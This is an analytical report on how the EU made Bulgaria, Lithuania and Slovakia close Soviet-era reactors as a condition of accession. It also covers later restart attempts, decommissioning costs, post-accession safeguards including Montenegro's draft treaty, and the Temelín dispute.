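On 13 October the Commission's president, Romano Prodi, presented reports on thirteen would-be members. Lithuania and Slovakia had joined the list of countries under consideration. Prodi said Bulgaria should not begin talks until it had set an acceptable closure date for the four old reactors at Kozloduy. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Bulgaria's deputy foreign minister replied that his government would settle the matter without delaying the talks.

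About seven weeks after the demand for a closure timetable, Bulgarian Prime Minister Kostov, who had dismissed it as a diktat, promised to close reactor units 1 and 2 before 2003 and units 3 and 4 earlier than planned. The enlargement commissioner, Günter Verheugen, said this met the conditions for opening talks, according to European Sources Online (1999). The Commission and the Bulgarian government recorded the promise in a document called an Understanding, and the EU's leaders invited Bulgaria to negotiate at their Helsinki summit that December.

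The Commission's threat was credible for two reasons. First, it had other applicants, so excluding Bulgaria would have done it little harm. Svensson's aid donors similarly find it easier to withhold money when another recipient is waiting. Second, Bulgarians wanted to join. Dimitrova (2008), in *From Bright Light to Blackout*, reports that public support for membership rose from around 50% in 1997 to around 80% in 1999, so a government that lost the invitation over four old reactors would have had to justify that to voters.

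Bulgaria closed units 1 and 2 on 31 December 2002, as it had promised in 1999 and five years later than it had promised in 1993. It had almost nothing to lose by ignoring the 1997 deadline, but by 2002 it was in the middle of membership talks and had a great deal to lose. The two deadlines are an imperfect test of whether a larger reward that the EU had not yet given made the difference, because the reactors were several years older by 2002 and the EU also provided far more money, €155 million between 1999 and 2003 against ECU 24 million in the first grant.

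### How the Council assessed safety

The member governments wanted a technical basis for their demands. In May 2001 the Atomic Questions Group, a committee of the Council (where the member governments meet), adopted a report on nuclear safety in all the applicant countries, including those without a power reactor. The report drew on the work of a special Working Party on Nuclear Safety. Its Type I recommendations had the highest priority and were supposed to produce firm commitments with fixed deadlines, while its Type II recommendations allowed a more flexible timetable. The Council then invited each applicant to accept the recommendations and say when it would carry them out.

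The working party met between February and May 2002 to check the answers, and the Council of the European Union's *Peer Review Status Report on Nuclear Safety in the Context of Enlargement* (2002) describes its method. The experts first looked for gaps in each country's reply and asked for any missing information that was urgently needed. They then considered whether the country had understood each recommendation, whether the measures it had already taken seemed adequate, and whether it had the money and staff to finish the rest on time. Finally, they compared their conclusions across countries to treat applicants consistently, and listed the items that needed further monitoring. All member states could take part as equals, and the experts could give only technical opinions.

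The working party also declared that it regarded the applicants' written replies as commitments. If a ministry gave a completion date in its answer to a questionnaire, the EU could then raise that date in the negotiations without having to bargain over it separately.

However, the review was a weak test of whether particular reactors needed to close. It relied mainly on the applicants' submissions and left the detailed assessment of each upgrade programme to the national regulator. It also took closure as given, since the experts had to take into account the closure commitments "made by or expected from" the three countries.

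The working party judged that, despite large improvements, it was not technically realistic to bring Ignalina up to the level of safety expected in the EU. The experts were seriously concerned that Lithuania had allowed the installation of an additional, independent shutdown system at the second reactor to be delayed from 2003 to May 2004. They considered that system very important to the case for running the reactor until 2009.

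The entries on Kozloduy and Bohunice V1 reaffirm the closure dates but contain no comparable judgement. The entry on Kozloduy, in Bulgaria, also recommends monitoring a set of upgrades at units 3 and 4, which the EU expected to be shut within four years.

Bulgaria had some reason to want a closer look at its old reactors. It had spent $311 million modernising them between 1991 and 2002, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Agrees to Decommission Kozloduy Units 3, 4* (2025). Critics of the closure cited a 2002 IAEA evaluation to argue that the upgraded units could run as safely as a Western plant for another eight or nine years.

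Even if that is right, less was at stake than the critics suggest. Eight or nine years from 2002 takes the reactors to 2010 or 2011, but according to the peer review, Bulgaria itself then expected to close unit 3 in 2008 and unit 4 in 2010. The 1999 press report gives 2006 and 2008. The EU wanted both closed by 2006, so on the peer review's dates it was asking Bulgaria to give up about two years of operation at unit 3 and four at unit 4.

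BTA also reports an estimate that closing all four units early cost the country more than €8 billion. Four 440-megawatt reactors running three-quarters of the time produce about 11.6 million megawatt-hours a year, worth about €580 million at an assumed price of €50 per megawatt-hour. At that rate, €8 billion is nearly fourteen years of sales before subtracting any costs. Whoever made the estimate must have assumed the reactors would run for much longer than eight or nine years, or counted other losses as well.

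### The 2002 concessions

Lithuania still had to commit to a closure date for the second reactor, and the EU wanted that date before the talks ended rather than in 2004. Lithuania worried that the EU might not fund the work to the end, because decommissioning takes about thirty years and Lithuania would have little leverage to secure payment once it had closed the plant. It was reluctant to commit without a clear indication of later support, but the Council refused to promise anything beyond 2006, when the EU's budget plan ran out, according to Times Higher Education's *Lithuania's Ignalina nuclear power plant*. Lithuania's foreign minister wanted the funding guarantee written into the accession agreement, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

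In June 2002 Lithuania agreed to close the first reactor before 2005 and the second by 2009, although it and the EU had not yet agreed on funding. Verheugen told reporters that the EU now had a "firm and clear commitment", according to VOA. In October the Lithuanian parliament approved an energy strategy that included both dates. The two sides argued over money until the Copenhagen summit in December. Lithuania had asked for €376 million for 2004 to 2006 and the same amount again for later years. It got €285 million and a promise of an unspecified amount of further help.

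Bulgaria gave way on 26 September 2002 and accepted 2006 as the closure date for units 3 and 4, provided that the Atomic Questions Group carried out a technical check and took the results into account. The two sides would close the energy chapter provisionally, then reopen it after the check, when they could review the dates. The energy minister said he would not mind fixing any date if the check was guaranteed. The European affairs minister saw no risk in asking for a check because she was confident that the reactors were safe.

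This let the government concede the date abroad while telling Bulgarians it might still change. The 2005 accession treaty kept the date and included no right to review it.

### What the treaties required

| | Ignalina (Lithuania) | Bohunice V1 (Slovakia) | Kozloduy 3 and 4 (Bulgaria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Unit 1 before 2005, unit 2 by 31 December 2009 | Unit 1 by 31 December 2006, unit 2 by 31 December 2008 | Both in 2006 |
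| Entry into the EU | 1 May 2004 | 1 May 2004 | 1 January 2007 |
| Aid with a stated sum | €285 million for 2004–2006 | €90 million for 2004–2006 | €210 million for 2007–2009 |
| Aid after that | "Adequate" further assistance, amount not stated | Need recognised, decision left for later | None mentioned |

Article 1 of Protocol No 4, on Ignalina, commits Lithuania to close the plant's two reactors by the stated dates and then to decommission them, which is an irreversible step. Article 2 sets up an aid programme for decommissioning, cleaner and more secure energy supplies, and help in keeping the plant's staff working safely until the end. The EU could pay up to 100% of the cost of some measures, whereas it normally expects the receiving state to contribute. Article 3 obliges the EU to provide "adequate additional Community assistance" after 2006. Article 4 is a safeguard clause for disruptions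 to Lithuania's energy supply.

Lithuania committed to exact closure dates, but the EU promised only "adequate" funding for the years after 2006, and Lithuania could not have known in 2003 how much that would be. The Council eventually set the sum at €837 million for 2007 to 2013, or about €120 million a year, compared with €95 million a year under the protocol and the €125 million a year that Lithuania had first requested.

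*Protocol No 9, on Bohunice V1.* Like Lithuania, Slovakia promised to close the reactors and then decommission them, but the EU made it a weaker promise in return. According to a European Parliament report (2005), the EU recognised in the protocol that the work would have to continue after 2006 and was a "significant financial burden" for Slovakia. The EU had bound itself to provide more money to Lithuania, but it did not do so for Slovakia.

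Article 30 of Bulgaria's Act of Accession (Council of the European Union, 2005) appears among the financial provisions, just after an article on farm and forestry payments. It first records that Bulgaria has closed units 1 and 2 "in line with its commitments". Bulgaria had made that promise only in the 1999 Understanding, which was never part of a treaty, and had closed both units before the accession treaty existed. Bulgaria then commits to closing units 3 and 4 in 2006 and decommissioning them. In return, the EU pays €70 million a year for three years for decommissioning, replacement energy and energy saving.

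The article calls these yearly sums tranches, but this report uses that word for payments that depend on a verified step, and these depend only on the calendar. Verification applied to individual projects. Much of the EU's money went through funds that the EBRD had set up in 2000, and the bank paid contractors directly once it had verified that they had completed a project. This was safer than the grants of 1993. The money for decommissioning rewarded closure, as similar grants for Chernobyl did, but the money for the wider energy sector was useful whether or not the reactors closed.

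The difference in dates matters more than the difference in sums. Although the three treaties had the same legal force, only Bulgaria had to meet its closure commitment before joining. The closure was due in 2006, and the EU was already aiming in 2003 to admit Bulgaria in 2007, so Bulgaria would still be waiting for membership, the main reward. Slovakia's two closures and both of Lithuania's came after entry.

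### Why only another treaty could change the dates

EU law has two levels. Primary law consists of the treaties between the member states. Secondary law consists of the regulations and directives that the EU's institutions make under those treaties and can amend by passing new ones. The protocols are an integral part of the accession treaty, so they are primary law.

Van Elsuwege discusses a case in which the Court of Justice considered a Council regulation that altered a protocol to the accession of Austria, Finland and Sweden. The Court held that nobody may suspend, amend or repeal such a protocol except by the procedure for revising the original treaties, unless the act of accession provides another way. That procedure requires every member state to agree and then ratify the change. The Court can interpret a protocol and strike down acts of the EU's institutions that conflict with it,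 but it cannot rule on whether the protocol itself is lawful.

Writing a closure date into primary law binds the promisee as well as the promisor. When Bulgaria missed its first deadline, the EBRD agreed to a postponement within four months. The Commission could not have done the same for Lithuania or Slovakia, even if it had wanted to, and an applicant that knows this has less reason to sign in the hope of a later extension. But primary law does not increase the penalty. A state that kept its reactor running would face the same infringement procedure as one that broke an ordinary directive, and perhaps an interruption of its aid.

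Declarations are much weaker than treaty provisions, because the Court takes them into account when interpreting the treaty but does not treat them as binding. The *Final Act* (2003) of the accession treaty, from Úřad vlády ČR, the Czech government office, contains 44 declarations, including the Czech promise to Austria about the Temelín plant.

### Were the conditions fair?

The EU asked applicants to meet a standard that it had never set for its members. In October 1999, as the Commission was demanding closure dates, its energy commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, said that each member state would decide whether to continue with nuclear power. Under the working party's rules, demands on applicants should be no stricter than the requirements in force in the EU, and the state where a reactor stood was responsible for its safety. Fixed closure dates are hard to reconcile with that national responsibility,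 and it is hard to see how anyone could check whether the demands were stricter when the EU had no common requirements.

The justification for closure was also weak, at least for the upgraded reactors. It rested on a judgement the G7 had made in 1992 about whole designs, before most of the upgrades, and the 2002 peer review did not reconsider it. The closure dates also did not match the level of danger. Ignalina's second reactor was of the Chernobyl type, and the experts said Lithuania could not realistically bring the plant up to standard, yet the reactor could run until 2009. Kozloduy 3 and 4 had to close in 2006, although the experts had said nothing of the kind about them. The Commission later acknowledged that the amounts of aid were the outcome of political negotiations, and the same is evidently true of the dates.

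Nobody forced these countries to join, and a union may legally set terms for new members that it doesn't apply to old ones. That is the usual defence of the closure dates, but it would excuse almost any condition. The EU's own conduct is a better defence. Germany was the only existing member that had reactors of the Kozloduy type, four of which it inherited at Greifswald when it reunified, and it shut them in 1990. The EU also shared the cost of the new members' closures, and it was beginning to accept rules for itself. In 2002 the Court of Justice ruled that the European Atomic Energy Community had the power to require its members to license nuclear plants, and the following January the Commission proposed a directive on nuclear safety.

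I find the reply convincing for Ignalina but only partly for Kozloduy 3 and 4, where a proper inspection before fixing the date would have cost little and removed the best argument against it. The Court has no power to review the terms of an accession treaty, so it could not have helped Bulgaria, and the dispute remained political. Dimitrova describes how opponents of the closures made Kozloduy a question of sovereignty and national dignity, and won over much of the public and the political elite. She writes that Bulgarians readily saw EU membership as a way out of their difficulties in 1999, but that by 2008 many associated it with power cuts.

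## Attempts to keep the reactors running after accession

Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia shut all eight reactors on time. The table's closure dates come from the European Commission. Its design dates, when each reactor would have reached the end of its planned life, come from the European Court of Auditors' *EU financial assistance for the decommissioning of nuclear plants* (2011).

| Reactor | Closed | Country joined the EU | End of design life |
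|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1 and 2 | 31 December 2002 | 1 January 2007 | 2004 and 2005 |
| Ignalina 1 | 31 December 2004 | 1 May 2004 | 2013 |
| Kozloduy 3 and 4 | 31 December 2006 | 1 January 2007 | 2011 |
| Bohunice V1, unit 1 | 31 December 2006 | 1 May 2004 | 2008 |
| Bohunice V1, unit 2 | 31 December 2008 | 1 May 2004 | 2010 |
| Ignalina 2 | 31 December 2009 | 1 May 2004 | 2017 |

Every closure came on the last day that the deadline allowed. Bulgaria shut Kozloduy 3 and 4 the day before it joined, when the other members could hardly have kept it out, so these two can almost be grouped with the four reactors due to close after entry. Bulgaria's accession treaty let the other members postpone its entry, but generally only by unanimous decision (Antena 3, *Prima țară care ar putea fi supusă unei perioade de probă*).

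Slovakia closed each reactor two years before the end of its design life, and Lithuania closed its two reactors nine and eight years early. These figures probably understate the lost operating time, since operators often run reactors past their design lives, as Slovakia had hoped to.

In 2008 and early 2009, politicians in all three countries tried to keep a reactor running or to bring one back.

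### Lithuania asks for three more years

Lithuania planned to replace Ignalina with a new nuclear plant, but Van Elsuwege notes that it could not open before 2015. From 2010 until then, the country would depend heavily on imported fuel, with Russia as the dominant supplier. In early 2008 the government put a former prime minister, Aleksandras Abišala, in charge of energy security talks with the Commission. He hoped to win permission to run Ignalina 2 until 2012.

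Lithuania raised the matter too late. Only a treaty amendment could change the closure date, and the member states had just finished negotiating one, the Lisbon Treaty of December 2007. Van Elsuwege suggests that Lithuania missed its chance by not raising Ignalina in those talks, because no other treaty revision was possible before the end of 2009.

In October 2008 the government held a non-binding referendum on the extension. Of those who voted, 91.4% were in favour, but turnout was too low for the result to count. That month the Commission's president, José Manuel Barroso, said the plant could not run until 2012. Abišala then admitted defeat on the extension, according to BNS's *Extention of Lithuanian N-plant's lifespan hanging by thread*.

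Nobody in Brussels could easily move the closure date, so the two sides bargained over compensation. EU leaders promised an energy plan for the Baltic states by December and offered Lithuania extra pollution permits for 2013 to 2020. That still left a gap between the closure and the new power cables to Poland and Sweden, which Lithuania hoped to have by 2015 or 2016. Abišala said he didn't know what the country would do in the first two or three years after the closure.

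Justinas Karosas, chairman of the Lithuanian parliament's foreign affairs committee, said the EU was firm because several of its countries were taking a new interest in nuclear power, and an accident at an old Soviet reactor would have discredited the idea. If he was right, the EU had its own reasons to enforce the promise, which made its refusal easier to believe.

### Slovakia prepares a restart

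Slovakia came much closer to breaking its promise. Three days after the cabinet's order of 10 January 2009, Prime Minister Robert Fico announced that the preparatory work on the Bohunice reactor was complete, as AFP's *Slovakia postpones nuclear reactor restart* (2009) reported. The nuclear regulator had already approved the restart, according to Balogová, and only the government's final decision remained.

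Within a day, on 11 January, the Commission said reconnecting the plant to the grid would be a serious violation of EU rules. On 12 January it warned of penalties, according to Energia.gr's *EU Says Slovakia Not Allowed To Restart Nuclear Power Plant* (2009). On 13 January its spokesman, Ferran Tarradellas, said officials had begun preparing an infringement procedure.

The member states were less united. Austria, whose border is close to Bohunice, demanded that the Commission enforce the treaty. But the Czech Republic held the EU presidency, and its prime minister, Mirek Topolánek, defended Fico's readiness to deal with a looming blackout that the EU could not prevent, according to DW's *Return to Nuclear Energy* (2009). Slovakia therefore had some reason to doubt that the other members would punish it.

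On 14 January the Slovak economy minister, Ľubomír Jahnátek, said that Brussels was giving his country the option of a restart "as a last resort after meeting certain conditions". The Commission did not say so publicly. WISE's *Gas crisis abused by nuclear lobby in Slovakia and Russia*, an article by anti-nuclear campaigners, two of them from Greenpeace, reports that Tarradellas said the same day that a restart would be illegal, and that the Commission asked Jahnátek for written proof of his case. The two accounts may describe the same conversation. The Commission had asked Slovakia to prove that it had no alternative, and Jahnátek could easily have taken that to mean that such proof would be enough to allow a restart.

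Fico had already postponed the decision, saying the network would remain stable for several days. About a week later the government dropped the plan, and Russian gas started flowing again around 21 January.

It is doubtful that Slovakia needed the reactor. The government argued that the gas shortage threatened the electricity network because backup generators ran on gas, and a fire had just shut two units at the Nováky power station. Jahnátek said the country was on the verge of a blackout. But the country's dominant power producer said it could keep supplies stable using its reserves. The Greenpeace campaigners added that gas supplied less than 6% of Slovakia's electricity, nearly all of it at peak times, when a reactor built for steady output is little help. The campaigners are not neutral, but the power producer had no obvious reason to play down the danger.

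### Bulgaria turns to its safeguard clause

On 6 January Bulgaria's president, Georgi Parvanov, called for a restart at Kozloduy. He relied on Article 36 of Bulgaria's accession terms, a safeguard clause for economic emergencies. World Nuclear News' *Gas fires up nuclear in Europe* reported that preparations to restart unit 3 would begin at once.

The gas crisis strengthened an existing campaign. The town of Kozloduy had already been lobbying for units 3 and 4, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body that reviews its members' plants, had said in January 2007 that there were no technical reasons to close them early. According to WISE, the plant had dismissed nobody since the closure, and the newspaper *Dnevnik* calculated that it had spent more than €20 million, on top of wages, keeping the two units fit to restart.

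A manager at the Kozloduy plant said that restarting reactors 3 and 4 would take six months. Russian gas was back in about two weeks, so the reactors could not have helped in the crisis that was supposed to justify reopening them. Meglena Kuneva, Bulgaria's member of the European Commission, told Bulgarian parliamentarians that the country would have to submit a detailed request and demonstrate an emergency that the reactors could relieve, and both reactors stayed shut.

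### What the EU could do about a restart

If Slovakia had gone ahead, the Commission's main remedy would have been the infringement procedure. The Commission first sends the government a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion that sets out the breach and a deadline for ending it. If the government still does not comply, the Commission can take the case to the Court of Justice. The Court's first judgment would only have declared that Slovakia had broken the law. To obtain a fine, the Commission would have had to bring a second case after Slovakia ignored the first judgment. The Court can order interim measures before it rules, but only once the Commission has brought a case.

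The procedure is too slow to punish a short breach. Slovakia said it would run the reactor only while the emergency lasted. If it had shut the reactor again after a few weeks, it would almost certainly never have paid a fine. Lithuania wanted three extra years, long enough for the Commission to win a first case and perhaps a second.

The EU could also have interrupted its financial aid, a possibility that Van Elsuwege mentions for Lithuania. This would have been much faster than going to court. The Commission committed the money one year at a time, and a committee of all the member states had to approve each decision, so the EU could have held back the next year's money. At the end of 2009 the Commission had yet to commit €249 million of Slovakia's aid for the period up to 2013, and €492 million of Lithuania's. Bulgaria's aid was due to run out in 2009. Bulgaria asked for an extension that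 year and received €300 million for 2010 to 2013, so it had a good reason not to quarrel with the Commission in January.

Cutting off the aid had a drawback, because some of it paid for the safe upkeep of closed reactors. Donors in the 1990s had faced the same problem with their repair grants.

The safeguard clauses offered a state that had made a commitment a lawful way out of it. Article 37 of the 2003 accession treaty, the general economic clause, let a new member ask for emergency measures to protect a region or a sector of its economy that was in serious trouble. The Commission decided which measures were necessary and on what terms. The measures could depart from the EU treaties and from the terms of accession, but only as far and for as long as strictly necessary. In a case on a similar clause for Greece, the Court had left the Commission wide discretion, so a government had little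 prospect of overturning a decision it disliked.

New members could apply only in the first three years after joining. Slovakia had a reactor ready to restart, but no legal route to do so because its right to apply had expired on 1 May 2007, twenty months before the gas crisis. Bulgaria could still apply until the end of 2009, but it had no reactor that could start in time. World Nuclear News wrote that Article 36 gave Bulgaria the right to resume generation in a national crisis, but it left out that the Commission had to agree.

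Article 4 of the Ignalina protocol, a special provision for Lithuania, kept the general safeguard clause available until 31 December 2012 if the country's energy supply was disrupted. Van Elsuwege explains why this was a weaker basis for running the reactor until 2012 than it appears. It was unclear whether the date was the last day for requesting measures or the last day on which they could apply. Lithuania would also have had to convince the Commission, with concrete evidence, that the closure was disrupting its supply.

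The clause's wording was a more basic obstacle. It applied "without any prejudice to the provisions of Article 1", which is the promise to close the plant, so it could not suspend that promise. Lithuania could use the clause only to seek smaller measures, such as more money or investment in power links with its neighbours. EU leaders offered roughly this kind of help in October 2008.

The drafting is clever because it gave Lithuania little to gain from exaggerating an emergency. Even a real one would bring it help but no extra time to close its reactors.

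### How soon a closed reactor could restart

These legal obstacles did not make a restart physically impossible. The second Bohunice reactor could have been running again within days because its fuel was still in the core, which also ruled out dismantling. Spent fuel gives off heat for years and must cool before it can be moved. Removal of the first reactor's fuel was not due to start until February 2009, more than two years after that reactor closed.

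A country can therefore break its promise to close a reactor most easily just after shutting it down. Restarting the reactor becomes harder with time, as the six-month figure for Kozloduy suggests, but the owner can slow this by keeping the staff and maintaining the equipment. The accession treaties set a date for shutting each reactor but not for removing its fuel. If they had also set a deadline for removing the fuel, the EU would have known when each closure was due to become hard to reverse.

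### Why the governments complied

Of the four reactors that Lithuania and Slovakia had promised to close, three closed more than two years after the countries joined the EU, which is odd if they had made the promise to gain membership. Mišík and Prachárová (2021), in *Perfect Compliance?*, treat this as a puzzle because the obligations were demanding and unpopular and the EU could no longer withhold membership. Several explanations are plausible.

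The end of the gas crisis partly explains why Slovakia didn't restart its reactor. Fico said that he would restart it if the situation became critical, and it never did. But the reactor was ready by 13 January 2009 and the gas returned about eight days later, so the government was already holding back while the crisis lasted. The end of the crisis doesn't explain Lithuania's decision, because Lithuania gave up its request before the gas stopped. If anything, the crisis strengthened Lithuania's case for keeping Ignalina, but it still closed the plant eleven months later.

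The legal duty was clear enough that the Commission could answer Slovakia within a day. Clear wording alone doesn't explain compliance, because Bulgaria had accepted equally clear dates in 1993 and ignored them. Unlike those dates, the later ones were backed by primary law and the Court.

The prospect of more EU money plausibly deterred Slovakia from running a reactor it had agreed to close. At an assumed price of €50 per megawatt-hour, a 440-megawatt reactor running around the clock produces electricity worth about €530,000 a day, or about €7 million in two weeks. The EU had still to commit hundreds of millions of euros, so risking that money would have made sense only if the government really feared a blackout.

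For Lithuania the comparison is much closer. If Ignalina 2 had run at 1,300 megawatts for three-quarters of the time from 2010 to 2012, its sales at the same price would have come to nearly €1.3 billion, before paying for fuel, wages and repairs. Lithuania would have risked losing the €492 million not yet committed and any aid after 2013, which turned out to be another €451 million. These figures are too rough to show whether the money alone would have been enough.

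The governments' reputations were at stake. Slovakia's foreign minister promised his Austrian counterpart that any restart would be as short as possible and that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could attend. A government that offers such assurances evidently cares what its neighbours think. A small state also needs other members' goodwill in later negotiations, though nobody can measure how much this matters.

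The evidence does not separate the last two explanations from each other or from the fear of a court case, because both countries expected more money, had a binding date and had a reputation to protect. Telling these motives apart would require a member that had already received all its aid but still had a reactor to close, and there was no such country. Closing the reactors may also have done less harm than the politicians claimed. The Commission reported in 2011 that the closures had not caused a blackout in any of the three countries.

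### The bill, and whether the closures are final

The EU had less success getting the reactors dismantled than getting them closed. The Court of Auditors reported in 2011 that the EU's €2.85 billion of aid up to 2013 would leave a shortfall of around €2.5 billion. The Commission had set up the programmes without working out the total cost, how much of it the EU should pay or when the aid should end. The power stations had also been slow to reorganise for dismantling.

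Five years after its earlier audit, the European Court of Auditors estimated in *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016) that decommissioning would cost at least €5.7 billion, 40% more than the 2010 estimate, and double that if the final disposal of the most dangerous waste was included. Lithuania was €1.6 billion short, compared with €92 million for Slovakia and €28 million for Bulgaria. It had also postponed the end of decommissioning at Ignalina from 2029 to 2038.

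The auditors concluded that the programmes had not created the right incentives for timely and cost-effective work. The EU paid most of the costs, including some of the wages of staff who maintained the closed plants, so a country lost little by going slowly. For the period from 2014, the EU set conditions that each country had to meet before receiving funds, but the auditors found that the Commission did not check them adequately.

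They also examined whether the closures had become irreversible. In 2011 the Commission had named four signs of this:

- safe maintenance of the plant until all the fuel is out;
- a decommissioning licence;
- a finished design for dismantling the reactor core;
- a start on dismantling inside the reactor building.

At the end of 2015, no plant fully met all four. Bohunice met the first two. Kozloduy met the first and had a licence only for units 1 and 2. Ignalina met none in full. Its second reactor still contained some fuel six years after closing, because the store for spent fuel was ten years late. The plant's decommissioning licence was not expected until 2022.

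The three governments insisted that the closures were already irreversible because a restart would no longer be technically viable or worth the cost. This is convincing at least for Bohunice, where workers had removed the turbines by 2015. Without turbines, a reactor cannot generate electricity, whatever the state of its core. The Commission's four signs are a better measure of progress in decommissioning than of the chance of a restart.

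Lithuania had another reason to delay. Until June 2014, a Lithuanian law prohibited irreversibly ending operations at Ignalina 1 before the country had secured the money for decommissioning. Lithuania had been promised only "adequate" aid and was unwilling to give up its leverage first. That leverage was probably slight by 2014, because the reactor had been shut for almost ten years.

The Commission said in 2011 that it did not foresee any EU support after 2020, and the auditors recommended ending the special programmes then unless a country could show a clear need. But the EU kept paying for Ignalina. A 2021 Council regulation provides €552 million for 2021 to 2027, so the plant still has EU funding in 2026, seventeen years after its last reactor closed. The EU had little choice, as Lithuania presumably knew, because abandoning a half-dismantled plant of the Chernobyl type would have endangered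 the EU's own citizens.

### Monitoring without much to withhold

When Bulgaria and Romania joined in 2007, the EU was also worried about their courts, so it set up the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism, under which the Commission reported on each country's progress with judicial reform after entry. The mechanism was supposed to be transitional, but the Commission didn't close it until September 2023, after concluding that both countries had met all the commitments in its reports, according to Mediafax's *Zece ani de probă*.

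Gateva, whose four stages of accession include one after entry, considers the mechanism's sanctions weak. The Commission could describe a failure in detail, but it had few benefits it could withdraw. The promises were also vaguer than a commitment to close a reactor by 1 January, which is easy to check. People can argue for years about whether a court system has become independent.

The EU's later disputes with Poland and with Hungary under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán made the weakness harder to ignore. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, points out in *Safeguards and post-accession conditionality for Montenegro* that governments in the two countries weakened independent institutions gradually, often without formally breaching a treaty. According to CEP's *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026), a 2023 proposal for admitting countries in stages recommended stronger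 safeguard clauses that would apply after entry, and the idea had spread widely by 2025. Marta Kos, the EU's enlargement commissioner, took it up, saying that law-abiding members would never notice the safeguards but that they "must bite hard" on those that went backwards (MINA, 2026).

### Montenegro's draft treaty

Montenegro, the candidate closest to joining, is the first country to negotiate such terms. European Western Balkans' *New safeguard mechanisms* (2026) reported that EU ambassadors set up a group to draft its accession treaty in April 2026. Mondo's *Evropska komisija predložila novine u modelu ulaska u EU* describes three kinds of safeguard that the Commission proposed that autumn. One set of clauses covers particular fields, such as the single market and justice. Under another provision, the Commission would monitor the country between signature and entry, and entry could be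 delayed if the country went back on its commitments. The third, which is new, is an "institutional" clause under which a member that seriously violated the EU's basic values could temporarily lose its vote in the Council.

The institutional clause would make membership partly divisible, because a new member would have its vote on probation. In the small model, a breach after entry brought an expected loss of 16, too little to protect a promise that cost 30 to keep. If losing its vote would cost a government 30 on top of the original 20, the expected loss rises to

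0.8 × 50 = 40,

and the promise holds. It fails again if the other members would act on only half of the breaches they detect.

This last point is the hardest part of the negotiations. The Commission wants a sanction it proposes to take effect within two weeks unless a qualified majority of governments (55% of member states, with 65% of the EU's population) rejects or amends it. Governments that wanted to avoid a quarrel could then let the sanction apply by doing nothing. The Friends of the Western Balkans, a group of seven member states including Italy, Austria and Slovakia, object that this gives the Commission too much power. Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, suggested requiring a qualified majority to approve each sanction. The Commission went back to its own version in the draft that governments discussed in late November, and Ireland is looking for another compromise.

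The Commission first wanted the clause to last fifteen years, which critics thought too long for a temporary measure. It has since accepted an Irish proposal of ten years with a possible extension of five. Digi24's *Muntenegru ar putea sta zece ani „în probe” după aderarea la UE* reports that the draft also provides for monitoring after entry, at the urging of Germany, France and the Netherlands. The sceptics reply that the EU already monitors its members through infringement procedures and annual reports on the rule of law.

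Governments also disagree about what should trigger the clause. Some want it to cover breaches of "sincere cooperation", the general duty of members to help the EU carry out its tasks. Others say this is so broad that large states could use it to discipline small ones that were only defending their interests, according to Mondo's *10 godina "pripravničkog staža" za Crnu Goru*. Under the broad version, a member that refused to close a nuclear plant might come within the clause. Van Elsuwege cites the same duty, under its older name of loyal cooperation, as one of the grounds on which Lithuania had to close Ignalina. A narrower clause would probably leave only an infringement procedure against such a member, which is what Slovakia would have faced in 2009.

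Montenegro's government says it has nothing to fear from the safeguards, but the country's president has warned that limits on voting could open a Pandora's box (Euronews, *EU voting limits could open Pandora's box, Montenegro president says*, 2026). The government hopes to finish the negotiations by the end of 2026, sign the treaty by June 2027 and join in 2028. The clause was still a draft at the start of December 2026.

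## Temelín, where upgrades were promised to a neighbour

The Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004 without having to close a reactor. The dispute over its entry concerned Temelín, a new plant about 60 kilometres from the Austrian border. The utility ČEZ was finishing two VVER-1000 reactors there, a design that the G7 had judged in 1992 to be worth upgrading. Austria, which has no nuclear power, wanted proof that the upgrades were good enough.

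In September 1999 a Commission official said that Temelín was not a problematic station and that starting it up should be no obstacle to Czech entry, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Austria relied on the EU's opening position in the accession talks, which required applicants to raise nuclear safety to the "state-of-the-art in the Union". Daniel Weselka, an Austrian official, argued that fixing the weaknesses the IAEA had listed for the plant would not meet that requirement. A safety manager at Temelín replied that its safety analysis met American and Czech requirements and followed IAEA guidelines. Both could have been right, because the EU had no common safety standards to define the state of the art.

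Austria could press the point because every member state had to agree before the EU closed a chapter of the talks or admitted a new member. Even if the other fourteen governments were satisfied with Temelín, Austria alone could hold up Czech accession.

### The Melk Protocol

On 12 December 2000 the Czech prime minister, Miloš Zeman, and the Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, reached an agreement in the Austrian town of Melk after nearly seven hours of talks mediated by the enlargement commissioner, Günter Verheugen. RFE/RL (2000) reported that the Czechs accepted new safety and environmental studies and an early-warning system, and promised not to start commercial operation of Temelín until the studies were complete. In return, Austria was to end the protesters' blockades of the border.

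The promise about commercial operation was weaker than it sounds, because a new reactor produces power during months of start-up tests before commercial operation begins. By the end of 2001 the Czech regulator had allowed ČEZ to raise Temelín's output from 75% to 90% of full power.

The protocol's safety chapter set up a "trialogue" between Austria, the Czech Republic and the Commission. The European Commission's *Working Paper Summarising the Outcome of the Expert Mission with Trilateral Participation* (2001) describes how it worked. Experts went to Vienna in February 2001 to collect Austria's concerns, heard the Czech answers in Prague and at the plant in March, and looked for solutions in Brussels in May. They ended up with 29 issues, of which they closed nine, left ten to an existing agreement between the two countries, and passed the ten most serious to other bodies for further review.

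Some of the answers described physical changes. After a pipe break inside the reactor building, for example, loose insulation could clog the screens through which the emergency pumps draw water. The Czechs had modified the screens, fastened the insulation differently and installed gauges to detect a blockage, and the experts closed the issue. The experts also closed an issue about three large gas pipelines 900 metres from the plant. The Czechs had added valves to limit how much gas could escape from a ruptured pipe, and they agreed to consider more gas detectors, although Czech experts thought these unnecessary.

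Other answers were promises of later work. Austria objected that ČEZ had started the first reactor without a full analysis of whether its pressure vessel would survive sudden cooling under pressure. The Czechs had calculated simpler operating limits, which they considered very cautious, and promised the full analysis within five years. They also promised to inspect certain pipe supports within four years and to prove their method of inspecting the vessel's welds by 2004. Counting from 2001, the analysis was due in 2006 and the pipe support inspection in 2005, after the Czech Republic had joined the EU and Austria had lost its veto.

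The Austrians also had trouble getting information. They wanted to read the plant's emergency procedures, which ČEZ had developed with the American company Westinghouse. The Czechs replied that Western countries did not usually review each other's procedures, and that readers without deep knowledge of the methods might misinterpret them. Detailed test results for some important steam valves belonged to the companies that had tested them.

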